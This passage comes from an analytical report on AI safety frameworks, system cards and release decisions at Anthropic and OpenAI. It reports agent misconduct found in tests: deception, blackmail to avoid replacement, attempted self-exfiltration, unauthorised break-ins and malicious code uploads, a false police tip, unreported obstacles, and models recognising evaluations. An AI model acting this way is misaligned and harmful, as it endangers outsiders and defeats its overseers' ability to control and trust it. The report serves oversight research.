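His argument depends on how likely such a model is, and no test in OpenAI's cards showed anything close to it. But dropping persuasion as a research category is the hardest part of the decision to defend, because a framework for future risks is meant for finding dangers before they arrive, and keeping the category would have taken OpenAI little effort.

A researcher from outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that it was reasonable for the company to deal with malicious persuasion through its terms of service. He also said that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and is a vaguer, more ambivalent risk than help with a biological or chemical attack.

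The argument that persuasion can do good as well as harm is strong. Researchers at Cornell and MIT have found that conversations with a chatbot can lead people to question conspiracy theories, and doctors and teachers also need to persuade people. A model that couldn't argue well would be much less useful. Rules about use can distinguish helpful persuasion from harmful persuasion, while a limit on ability would restrict both. Helping a novice make a pathogen has almost no comparable benefit.

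The claim about testing is weaker, because it combines several questions. It is indeed almost impossible to test before release whether a model could change the result of an election, but much easier to check whether it will try to persuade someone of something harmful. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) describes a method in which a second model reads each message and scores it from 0 to 100 for how far it attempts to move the user towards a given belief. The score doesn't depend on whether the user was persuaded, so the test needs no human participants and a company could run it on every release. Testing whether a model can change opinions in a conversation is harder than this but easier than testing its effect on an election, since it requires a survey of real people, which OpenAI had managed for GPT-4o.

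### Google DeepMind's threshold

Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion and added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a critical capability level, its term for a threshold. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. When a model reaches such a level, the company's procedure is to review the case for its safety before an external launch.

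In May, thezvi criticised OpenAI's revision and praised the old framework for including persuasion, a risk that the other companies' frameworks left out. By the autumn, the other companies' frameworks included it and OpenAI's did not.

Google DeepMind's threshold covers only large effects in high-stakes situations, not every convincing argument, which also addresses some of the doubts about persuasion as a category. But "substantially" and "severe" still leave a lot to the company's judgement, much as "country-wide change agent" did at OpenAI. Unlike OpenAI, which dropped the category, Google DeepMind has to keep deciding whether its models have reached the threshold.

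### What larger experiments found

Two large studies published in December 2025 give a better idea of how persuasive chatbots are. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Participants talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers compared participants' views with those of people who had not heard the argument.

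On average, a conversation moved people by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, and the most persuasive combination of methods moved them by about 16. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and telling it how to argue raised it by up to 27%. Using a larger model or tailoring the argument to the individual made less difference. The models were most persuasive when their replies contained many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

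The effect lasted longer than in OpenAI's voice study, with 36% to 42% of it remaining about a month later. One possible reason is that OpenAI asked about party preference, which is probably more stable than an opinion on a single policy that someone has rarely thought about.

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, 2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

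The participants had all agreed to join a study, and they paid attention to the chatbot. A real campaign would first have to get voters to start a political conversation with a machine and stay in it, while its opponents did the same. A shift of a few points on a scale also changes far fewer votes than one might expect. These results do not resemble the high level in OpenAI's old framework, let alone the critical one, and do not show that persuasion meets the company's definition of severe harm. They are compatible with its decision to stop treating persuasion as a potential catastrophe.

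The two studies do not support OpenAI's decision to stop rating persuasion. Both teams measured persuasion with ordinary surveys, and the larger one detected differences between models and between ways of using them. A useful release test would need to account for those differences. If training and instructions matter more than model size, testing a chatbot with its normal settings will understate what a determined campaign could do with it. OpenAI had planned for this in 2023, when it promised to test versions of its models specially trained for each kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place.

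## When biological and cyber findings restricted a release

The best evidence that a test result can change a release comes from biological and cyber abilities, which OpenAI kept in its framework when it dropped persuasion. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each launched a product with new safeguards because the company could not rule out that the product would help a novice make a biological weapon. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its most capable model from the public because of the model's hacking ability. It released a successor with safeguards nine weeks later.

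### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did somewhat better than its predecessors on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. The model was far enough below the company's threshold to launch with ordinary protections, but Anthropic acknowledged that models in the near future might need stronger ones. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to apply the stronger protections to its next top model, Claude Opus 4, even if testing had not shown that they were necessary.

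The threshold was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some of the stand-in tasks, and some outside red teamers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation, improved less and did not come close to the threshold.

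When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established whether the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic explained at the time that its Responsible Scaling Policy also required the stricter protections for any model it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold. This uncertainty was therefore enough to require the protections for Opus 4, although the company described its decision as precautionary.

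The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that scan requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous content. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks. It used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers that define it, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the classifiers.

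Anthropic released the full Opus 4 model to the public but blocked some answers, and vetted organisations could apply for exemptions. It reserved the right to remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Eleven months later, a newer model still had protections that Anthropic considered at least as strong.

This counts as a safeguard before release under the classification used here, and it is one of the clearest follow-ups in the public record because Anthropic named a risk when it launched one model and addressed that risk in the next. Publishing the warning may have added some pressure, but Anthropic's own policy would have required a response even if nobody outside the company had read the warning.

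### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI faced a similar uncertainty two months later with ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web, runs code and carries out tasks for its user. The company's high biological rating was meant for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), dated 17 July, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could do this, but it applied the high rating anyway. Its earlier models had already been close, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model past the threshold.

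ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on a set of virology questions. But it correctly answered four of SecureBio's ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's o3. Experts who tried it thought it could do days of research in minutes, but that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an independent analysis, judged ChatGPT Agent's overall performance on dangerous tasks similar to o3's. It also noted that OpenAI was, for the first time, arguing that a system was safe because of its safeguards rather than because the model lacked dangerous abilities. The results were ambiguous enough that OpenAI could probably have defended a lower rating and avoided the extra work.

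OpenAI trained the model to refuse help with weapons and to avoid detailed practical advice on dual-use biology, meaning research that could be used for medicine or for an attack. It also built a two-stage monitor that covered all the product's traffic. A fast classifier flagged anything about biology, and a reasoning model then checked whether the answer was safe to show. On deliberately difficult examples, the second stage caught 84% of the dangerous content, and about 35% of its alarms were false. OpenAI accepted blocking some legitimate work in order to catch more dangerous content.

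Testing before the launch led to further fixes. Sixteen specialists with relevant doctorates sent OpenAI 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded its internal limits for biological risk. The company either fixed the problem or decided on review that its rules allowed the content. FAR.AI, an outside testing group, found three partial weaknesses, though it considered the product more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models.

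Everything except detailed dual-use biology remained available to the public, and OpenAI planned a less restricted version for vetted researchers. In August 2025, OpenAI also gave the high rating to GPT-5's reasoning model, again without definitive evidence. In May 2026, it gave GPT-5.5 Instant high ratings in both biology and cybersecurity, the first time it had done so for an Instant chat model.

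### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

Anthropic went further in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. In testing, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. These abilities can help people repair software, but they could also make attacks faster. Anthropic therefore offered the model only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

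In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator thezvi called Anthropic's model of that name the first since GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator, that a developer initially withheld from all public use. Anthropic still published a system card for the model.

Anthropic stated in a footnote to the card that the decision to restrict the release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The company used the policy to assess biological and chemical weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It reported its tests of hacking ability in a separate part of the card. A reader who checked only the policy's thresholds would have expected a normal launch.

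Anthropic said that it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. Access then changed several times:

| Date in 2026 | General public | Vetted users |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | No access to Mythos Preview | Project Glasswing partners |
| 9 June | Fable 5, with safeguards | Mythos 5, with cyber safeguards lifted |
| Later in June | Fable 5 suspended | Mythos 5 suspended |
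| By 1 July | Fable 5 restored with a new classifier | Mythos 5 restored |
| 6 August | Far fewer blocked biology questions on Fable 5 | No change announced |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2, with safeguards | Mythos 5.2, through two expanded verification programmes |

By June, Project Glasswing had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

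Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, as do the later 5.1 versions. Fable's classifiers covered most of biology and chemistry as well as hacking, but Anthropic reported at launch that they passed requests to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The biological safeguards were much broader than those for Opus 4. Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough, because models had become better at practical science and well-resourced groups might misuse them. Models of this class outperformed specialised software on one design task from gene-therapy research, even though Anthropic had not trained them for that task.

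Outside testers in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting faults, spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets around the safeguards for many kinds of request. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic disclosed this at launch and warned that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible.

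Within weeks, a jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The episode counts as a temporary withdrawal followed by a new safeguard. Anthropic had disclosed that its defences might fail, but it made these changes only after they did and the government intervened.

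In August, Anthropic relaxed the biological safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company was passing about 85% fewer biology requests to another model. Anthropic had spent several weeks rewriting the rules its classifiers use to separate permitted from restricted content. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results now got through much more often, but dual-use work in areas such as virology remained off limits.

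Anthropic still maintained that Fable 5 could give a would-be weapon maker "significant uplift", meaning help unavailable elsewhere. It justified loosening the safeguards by saying that better classifiers could let harmless questions through without also releasing dangerous answers. The 85% figure supports only the claim about harmless questions. To check the claim about dangerous answers, an outsider would need to know how many dangerous requests the classifiers caught before and after the change.

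### OpenAI's restrictions on cyber-capable models

OpenAI also divides access to its cyber-capable models, but its framework includes a threshold for hacking ability. A model reaches the high level if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful to attackers. OpenAI must then protect the model against theft, and must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it outside the company.

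ChatGPT agent did not reach this level in July 2025. By June 2026, OpenAI gave unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The public could still use models with a high cyber rating, such as GPT-5.5 Instant, with safeguards.

The framework already allowed this kind of restriction. In April 2025, OpenAI had listed "trust-based access" among the ways to show that a dangerous ability would not cause severe harm. The argument is that a company that knows who its users are and has reason to trust them can give them abilities that would be too risky to offer to anonymous users.

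### What made the companies act

For Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and OpenAI's cyber-capable models alike, the company had set a threshold before testing and had committed to specific protections for any model that crossed it. It had also made someone responsible for judging the evidence. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommended the high biological rating for ChatGPT agent and then judged whether the safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic gives the final decision on how a new model affects its risk assessment to an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer.

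This arrangement matters most when the evidence is unclear. Neither company had proof that its model could help a novice make a weapon. Without a rule, each could have launched its model and promised further study, as OpenAI did with emotional reliance. Under the rules, staff had a specific question to answer and could not easily ignore an uncertain answer.

Mythos Preview is an exception because Anthropic restricted it even though no threshold required this. A formal rule is not always necessary, then, when a danger is obvious and immediate. Testers could watch the model break into real software, whereas nobody can safely test whether a novice would succeed in making a biological weapon. But a company can freely lift a restriction it adopted voluntarily. The formal rules are not legally binding either, since a company can rewrite its own policy. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its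 safety commitments*, a forum post from the time of the Opus 4 launch, stressed that such plans were voluntary and the US had no binding rules for the most advanced models.

### Whether the restrictions were commercially convenient

Another possible explanation is that companies restrict a release when doing so costs them little. The two cases from 2025 fit this well. Few customers need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, so both companies could still sell nearly all of what they had built. Anthropic also expected its classifiers to affect only a narrow range of legitimate requests and to need moderate extra computing power.

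Withholding Mythos Preview looks more expensive because Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model, though Anthropic may have lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone anyway. At Fable 5's launch, the company planned to include that model in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra until capacity allowed. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much as Fable 5. The restriction may even have helped the business by introducing Mythos Preview to important organisations and drawing attention to its power.

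Anthropic chose partners that maintain critical software and limited them to cybersecurity. A shortage of capacity does not explain these limits, because a company that only wanted to ration a scarce product could have sold it to the highest bidders for any purpose. Fable 5's safeguards likewise depend on the subject of a request, not on how much computing it needs. These safeguards frustrated paying customers, and Anthropic also required businesses to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could detect attacks.

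Some safeguards serve both safety and commercial purposes. Fable 5 also passes requests to an older model when a classifier detects distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another. Anthropic says it is concerned that someone could release a copy without safeguards, but blocking distillation also protects the company from competitors.

The risk findings explain which users and subjects the companies restricted, but commercial conditions probably made those restrictions easier to impose. None of these cases shows what a company would do if the only adequate response were to abandon a product it could sell to millions of people.

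### How OpenAI changed its rules

The framework that OpenAI applied to ChatGPT agent was only three months old. The company had added a clause in April 2025 for the possibility that a rival releases a model with high or critical abilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argued that its own precautions would then reduce the world's overall risk by less. If it can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements in that area, provided that it:

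- finds that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support this claim.

The argument for the clause is that withholding an ability protects nobody if attackers can easily get it elsewhere. But each company might then adopt the standards of the least careful one. OpenAI's third condition is meant to prevent this, but the company could meet it by being only slightly safer than a reckless competitor.

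*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent critique, welcomed the clause, partly because OpenAI could then more easily admit that its safeguards were inadequate. Its author did not trust the company to stay more protective than its rivals, but preferred a public promise to none. OpenAI also lets its advisory group consider the risk from other companies' models when judging whether safeguards are sufficient, so a rival's release could influence a decision even if OpenAI never formally invokes the clause.

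The same revision weakened outside checks. In the old framework, OpenAI promised that qualified independent parties would audit its test results, a commitment it ignored, according to the critique. Under the new framework, OpenAI decides whether a release warrants outside evaluation. The central requirement is also vague. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, but OpenAI does not specify how much risk may remain. It also does not specify whether a model must be able to help most novices or only a rare few to meet the biological threshold.

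Other changes made the rules stricter or more sensible. OpenAI added safeguards against a model acting against its developers' wishes during internal use. It also dropped a plan to judge misuse safeguards by rerunning the capability tests with those safeguards in place. A model can refuse every direct question in such a test and still answer someone who uses a jailbreak.

### How Anthropic changed its rules

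Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally in February 2026, with version 3.0, and made a much smaller update in April. Before version 3.0, it had to decide which AI Safety Level each model required. It no longer attaches these levels to its thresholds, but it must still state whether a model has crossed a threshold. It must also assess the overall risk from its models and publish regular risk reports. When it releases a significantly more capable model, it must explain how that model affects the latest report.

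The new policy requires more information than the old one. A model can stay just below every threshold and still add to the total risk, and an overall assessment should reveal this. But outsiders could check fairly easily whether Anthropic had activated a named level of protection. A long argument that risk is low is harder to check, particularly when the company admits that it increasingly relies on subjective judgement. If Anthropic believes its safeguards are sufficient, it may also write less about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

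Whether Mythos Preview crossed one of Anthropic's biological thresholds depended on how Anthropic read it. The threshold covers models that can significantly help expert-backed teams create new weapons far deadlier than those behind past catastrophes. Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such teams "significant help" by making them more productive. It adopted a narrower reading that requires a model to provide something like continuous access to a world-leading expert, and planned to revise the wording to match.

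The narrower reading is reasonable, since a word processor also makes weapons scientists more productive. Anthropic also had evidence for its conclusion. In one trial, neither biology graduates using the model nor the model working alone produced a plan without critical flaws, while experts consistently produced largely workable ones. But Anthropic decided what the threshold meant after testing a model that might have crossed it, and a threshold constrains a company much less if the company can interpret it after seeing the results.

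### Why withheld models are hard to count

Mythos Preview is unusual because Anthropic announced it was withholding the model and explained why. Most decisions of this kind probably remain private. For *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others to stop training new ones.

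The companies confirmed only part of this. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to improve security, and that it might hold back in future "even when it costs us".

The report is good evidence of serious concern within both companies, but it can't be used to count withheld models. The sources are anonymous, and employees' fears don't show that a company decided to withhold a model. A model may also be unreleased because it is unfinished, too expensive to run or intended only for research. A model that seems to have been withheld may turn out to have been delayed, if the company later adds safeguards and launches it. A delay before training is even harder to classify, because there is no model yet to withhold.

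A company's staff can still use a model that it withholds from customers. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced that it would not release the model to the public. Mills reports that unreleased models produced major mathematical proofs and also caused serious security incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face. Counting cancelled launches would therefore miss some of the risk, which begins when a company's own staff start using the model.

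## Unwanted behaviour by AI agents from one system card to the next

An AI agent is a model that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. System cards report how often agents in tests deceive people, ignore limits or cause damage. If a developer puts successive models through the same scenario, comparing how often each one misbehaves should show whether a fault disclosed in one model became rarer in the next.

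### Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which had also tested GPT-4o, to check an early version for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that this version used strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. The model sometimes kept up the deception when questioned, and it tried to forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but still advised Anthropic not to release that version to customers or use it internally.

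Anthropic had seen much the same behaviour in its own tests. The early version often followed harmful instructions in its system prompt, and Anthropic attributed most of the problem to this excessive obedience. In simulations, the model bought stolen identities and advised on attacks against infrastructure. While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out of training the only fine-tuning dataset that included harmful system prompts. It restored the data, and made several other changes to the training because it did not think the omission was the only cause.

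In one set of tests, the system prompt told the model to deceive the app's users, for instance by selling them sham medical products. Early versions complied almost every time, while the released model did so about as rarely as earlier Claude models. This fault led to a safeguard before release. Apollo's advice may have added urgency, but Anthropic already had the same evidence from its own staff.

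Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the released model, and inferred from similar scenarios in its own automated audits that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* includes the criticism that it was strange not to bring Apollo back, and the view that companies that admit no risks are far worse. Most of Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue a goal at any cost, so a second round would have revealed little about ordinary use, but it would have let readers directly compare the version Apollo warned about with the one Anthropic sold.

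Two other faults remained in the released model. One was blackmail. In a fictional scenario, the model read emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails said the replacement shared its values. Earlier models did this less often. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement, and the model strongly preferred ethical pleas when it could make them. Anthropic's account of the test describes no remedy, so the provisional conclusion is that the blackmail finding did not change the released model.

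The second fault was that the model generally kept trying to copy itself out of Anthropic's servers when a scenario made it appear that it had already begun. Anthropic added training against this so late that the behaviour was "still largely present in the final model", and relied on its security to prevent a real escape.

According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company later traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and said it had fully removed the behaviour from newer models. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog makes a weaker claim, that the company has made "substantial progress" on the original blackmail tests. It also describes newer failures in simulated workplaces, such as agents altering records or hiding a code change.

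Training can improve a model's score on one test without improving its behaviour elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas. The models did better on that test but not in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, and cut its misbehaviour on the same test to about zero. A low blackmail score is therefore stronger evidence that behaviour has improved when the model has also improved on tests it was not trained for.

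### Recklessness in Claude Mythos 5

In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic disclosed that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, and rated its overall behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. Over the next three months, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests.

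The models were told in the test instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, as Anthropic explained in a September assessment. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to access a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that its environment was simulated.

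In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe that nothing was real. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 test with stronger clues that the targets were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence to justify continuing.

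In a separate incident, Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. In the worst case, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

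Anthropic acknowledged that it had reported milder forms of this behaviour in previous cards, and that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect anything so severe. The disclosures had been accurate, but they had not led Anthropic to test for the combination that caused the incidents, an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It added such a test afterwards, along with others that recreate parts of the incidents.

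Newer models did better in two sets of tests. One set involved a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model from reaching anything outside it, which Anthropic had deliberately made easy to escape. The figures for that sandbox come from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

| What Anthropic measured | Mythos 5 | Newer models |
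|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take a severely harmful action in a recreated incident | About 80% | About 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 |
| Use of credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox | 39% of scenarios | 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 |

Most of the drop from 39% to about 3% had happened by 22 September, the date of the Opus 5.5 card. The further fall to 3.1% in November is too small to count as progress. These figures don't estimate how often the models would do this in normal use, since Anthropic set up the sandbox to make the behaviour easy.

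Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5, but more alignment training reduced it in an experiment. The company thinks such training may account for some of the improvement. If so, the training counts as a later safeguard that also reaches the public, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, like their predecessors, share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Judging by the timing and by how closely the new tests match what went wrong, the incidents prompted much of this work, which the June disclosure alone had not done.

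A model can also improve on one fault while getting worse on another. Opus 5.5 rarely left the weakened sandbox, but when it worked as an agent without its production safeguards, Anthropic found that it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also helped with legitimate security work more often than the others, so some of that decline may be a side effect of fewer needless refusals.

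### Unreported obstacles in GPT-6.2

OpenAI reported similarly mixed results in November 2026. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

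This fault affects ordinary customers more directly than blackmail or hacking does, though it sounds minor by comparison. Someone who asks an agent to analyse five files may act on an incomplete answer if the agent doesn't tell them it could open only four.

OpenAI responded by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, and found that they substantially reduced the omissions. Adding instructions does not retrain the model, so a business that builds its own agent on GPT-6.2 would need similar instructions. OpenAI's announcement therefore supports recording a safeguard for Codex and "cannot be determined" for other products until OpenAI documents a safeguard for them. The models' test scores do not reflect the Codex safeguard, which may also hide the decline from someone who tries only Codex.

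### Changes in testing and changes in products

Anthropic's next disclosure concerned less serious behaviour. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, the company described four kinds of action:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
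- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders, a case covered in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The impact was minimal, and the website marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable".

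Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders from the company's tests, but customers who let Claude browse the web still get the same model, with whatever safeguards that product has. The suspension may also make testing less informative, because testers cannot see how a model without internet access would treat a real website.

Anthropic had already tightened its test environments in August. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also paused some training and reassigned teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their old work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

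| Response | Direct effect on released products |
|---|---|
| UK AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in cyber tests | None |
| Anthropic suspends live internet access in internal evaluations | None |
| Anthropic blocks escape attempts in test environments | None |
| Anthropic adds pre-release tests for reckless behaviour | None unless Anthropic acts on a bad result |
| Anthropic expands alignment training | Changes newer Claude models |
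| OpenAI adds instructions about reporting obstacles | Changes Codex |

The new pre-release tests count as a changed rule. Measures that secure a test environment are also worth recording, because the incidents harmed people outside the companies. However, these measures should not count as a fix for the model.

Anthropic's released products already had some protection. The company switched off its cyber safeguards for the tests in which the break-ins occurred, as is usual in such evaluations. It later found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth, and that a separate safeguard in Claude Code, its coding product, would have blocked two of them. The published misbehaviour rates therefore describe a model with fewer safeguards than most customers have.

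### When a model suspects a test

Before-and-after scores are useful only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real work. If a newer model recognises more tests and behaves better in the ones it recognises, its score will improve even if its behaviour outside tests stays the same.

Early Claude models seldom said they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic found possible signs of test awareness in five of 414 audit transcripts from Opus 4. By June 2026, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicions significantly more often than earlier models. In the Mythos 5 card, the company warned that models do not always say when they are aware of a test, so counting their remarks misses some cases.

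For later models, Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. A judge model scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant that the audited model's awareness of being tested was linked to a specific choice. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

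UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports results from December in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure is not comparable with the 43%, because a model can consider a possibility without acting on it. But it means that testers could observe the model without any sign of suspicion in only 4% of cases.

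A rough calculation shows why this difference matters for the sandbox scores. Suppose test awareness had no effect on Mythos 5's rate of 39%, and Mythos 5.2 behaves just like Mythos 5 except that it never misbehaves when awareness affects its choice. If awareness affected 43% of scenarios, the rate would fall only to about 22%, so most of the drop to 3.1% would have to come from something else, such as better training. If awareness affected 96%, the rate would fall to 1.6%, so awareness alone could explain the whole improvement. Neither percentage comes from the sandbox test, and Mythos 5 also had significant test awareness, so the calculation only illustrates how wide the uncertainty is.

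According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better after the incidents because of better training or because they recognised they were being tested. Cheema argues that Anthropic measures how often models recognise tests but offers little or no estimate of how much this changes their behaviour, or in which direction.

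A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well to pass, or may take more risks because it thinks nobody can get hurt, so tests could make harmful behaviour look either less or more common than it is in real use. In Anthropic's recreated incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Their rate of about 30% could therefore be higher than the rate in real use.

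However, a model's claim that its situation is simulated is a poor reason to dismiss its bad behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model's awareness of being tested is therefore a stronger reason to doubt a good result than a bad one.

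Repeated tests by an outside body would help, particularly if it kept some scenarios private so that developers could not train on them. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without sending it to the UK AI Security Institute, the first time it had done so for any model, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The institute therefore had no pre-release results of its own for the first Mythos model released after the incidents, which was also the version in which Anthropic first reported an improvement.

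## System cards as evidence in lawsuits

People who believe an AI product has hurt them can sue the company and use its system card as evidence of what it knew and when. The company can't prevent these lawsuits, although it can rewrite its own safety framework. Since August 2025, families, individual users and nine US states have sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT. None of these cases appears to have had a verdict, settlement or trial date by early December 2026.

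### What a published warning can prove

Plaintiffs can use a system card that describes a risk to help show that a harm was foreseeable and that the company knew about the risk. The card can also help show that the company misled the public, if the company advertised the product as safe while describing a danger in its technical reports. But the company can cite the same passage to argue that it disclosed the risk.

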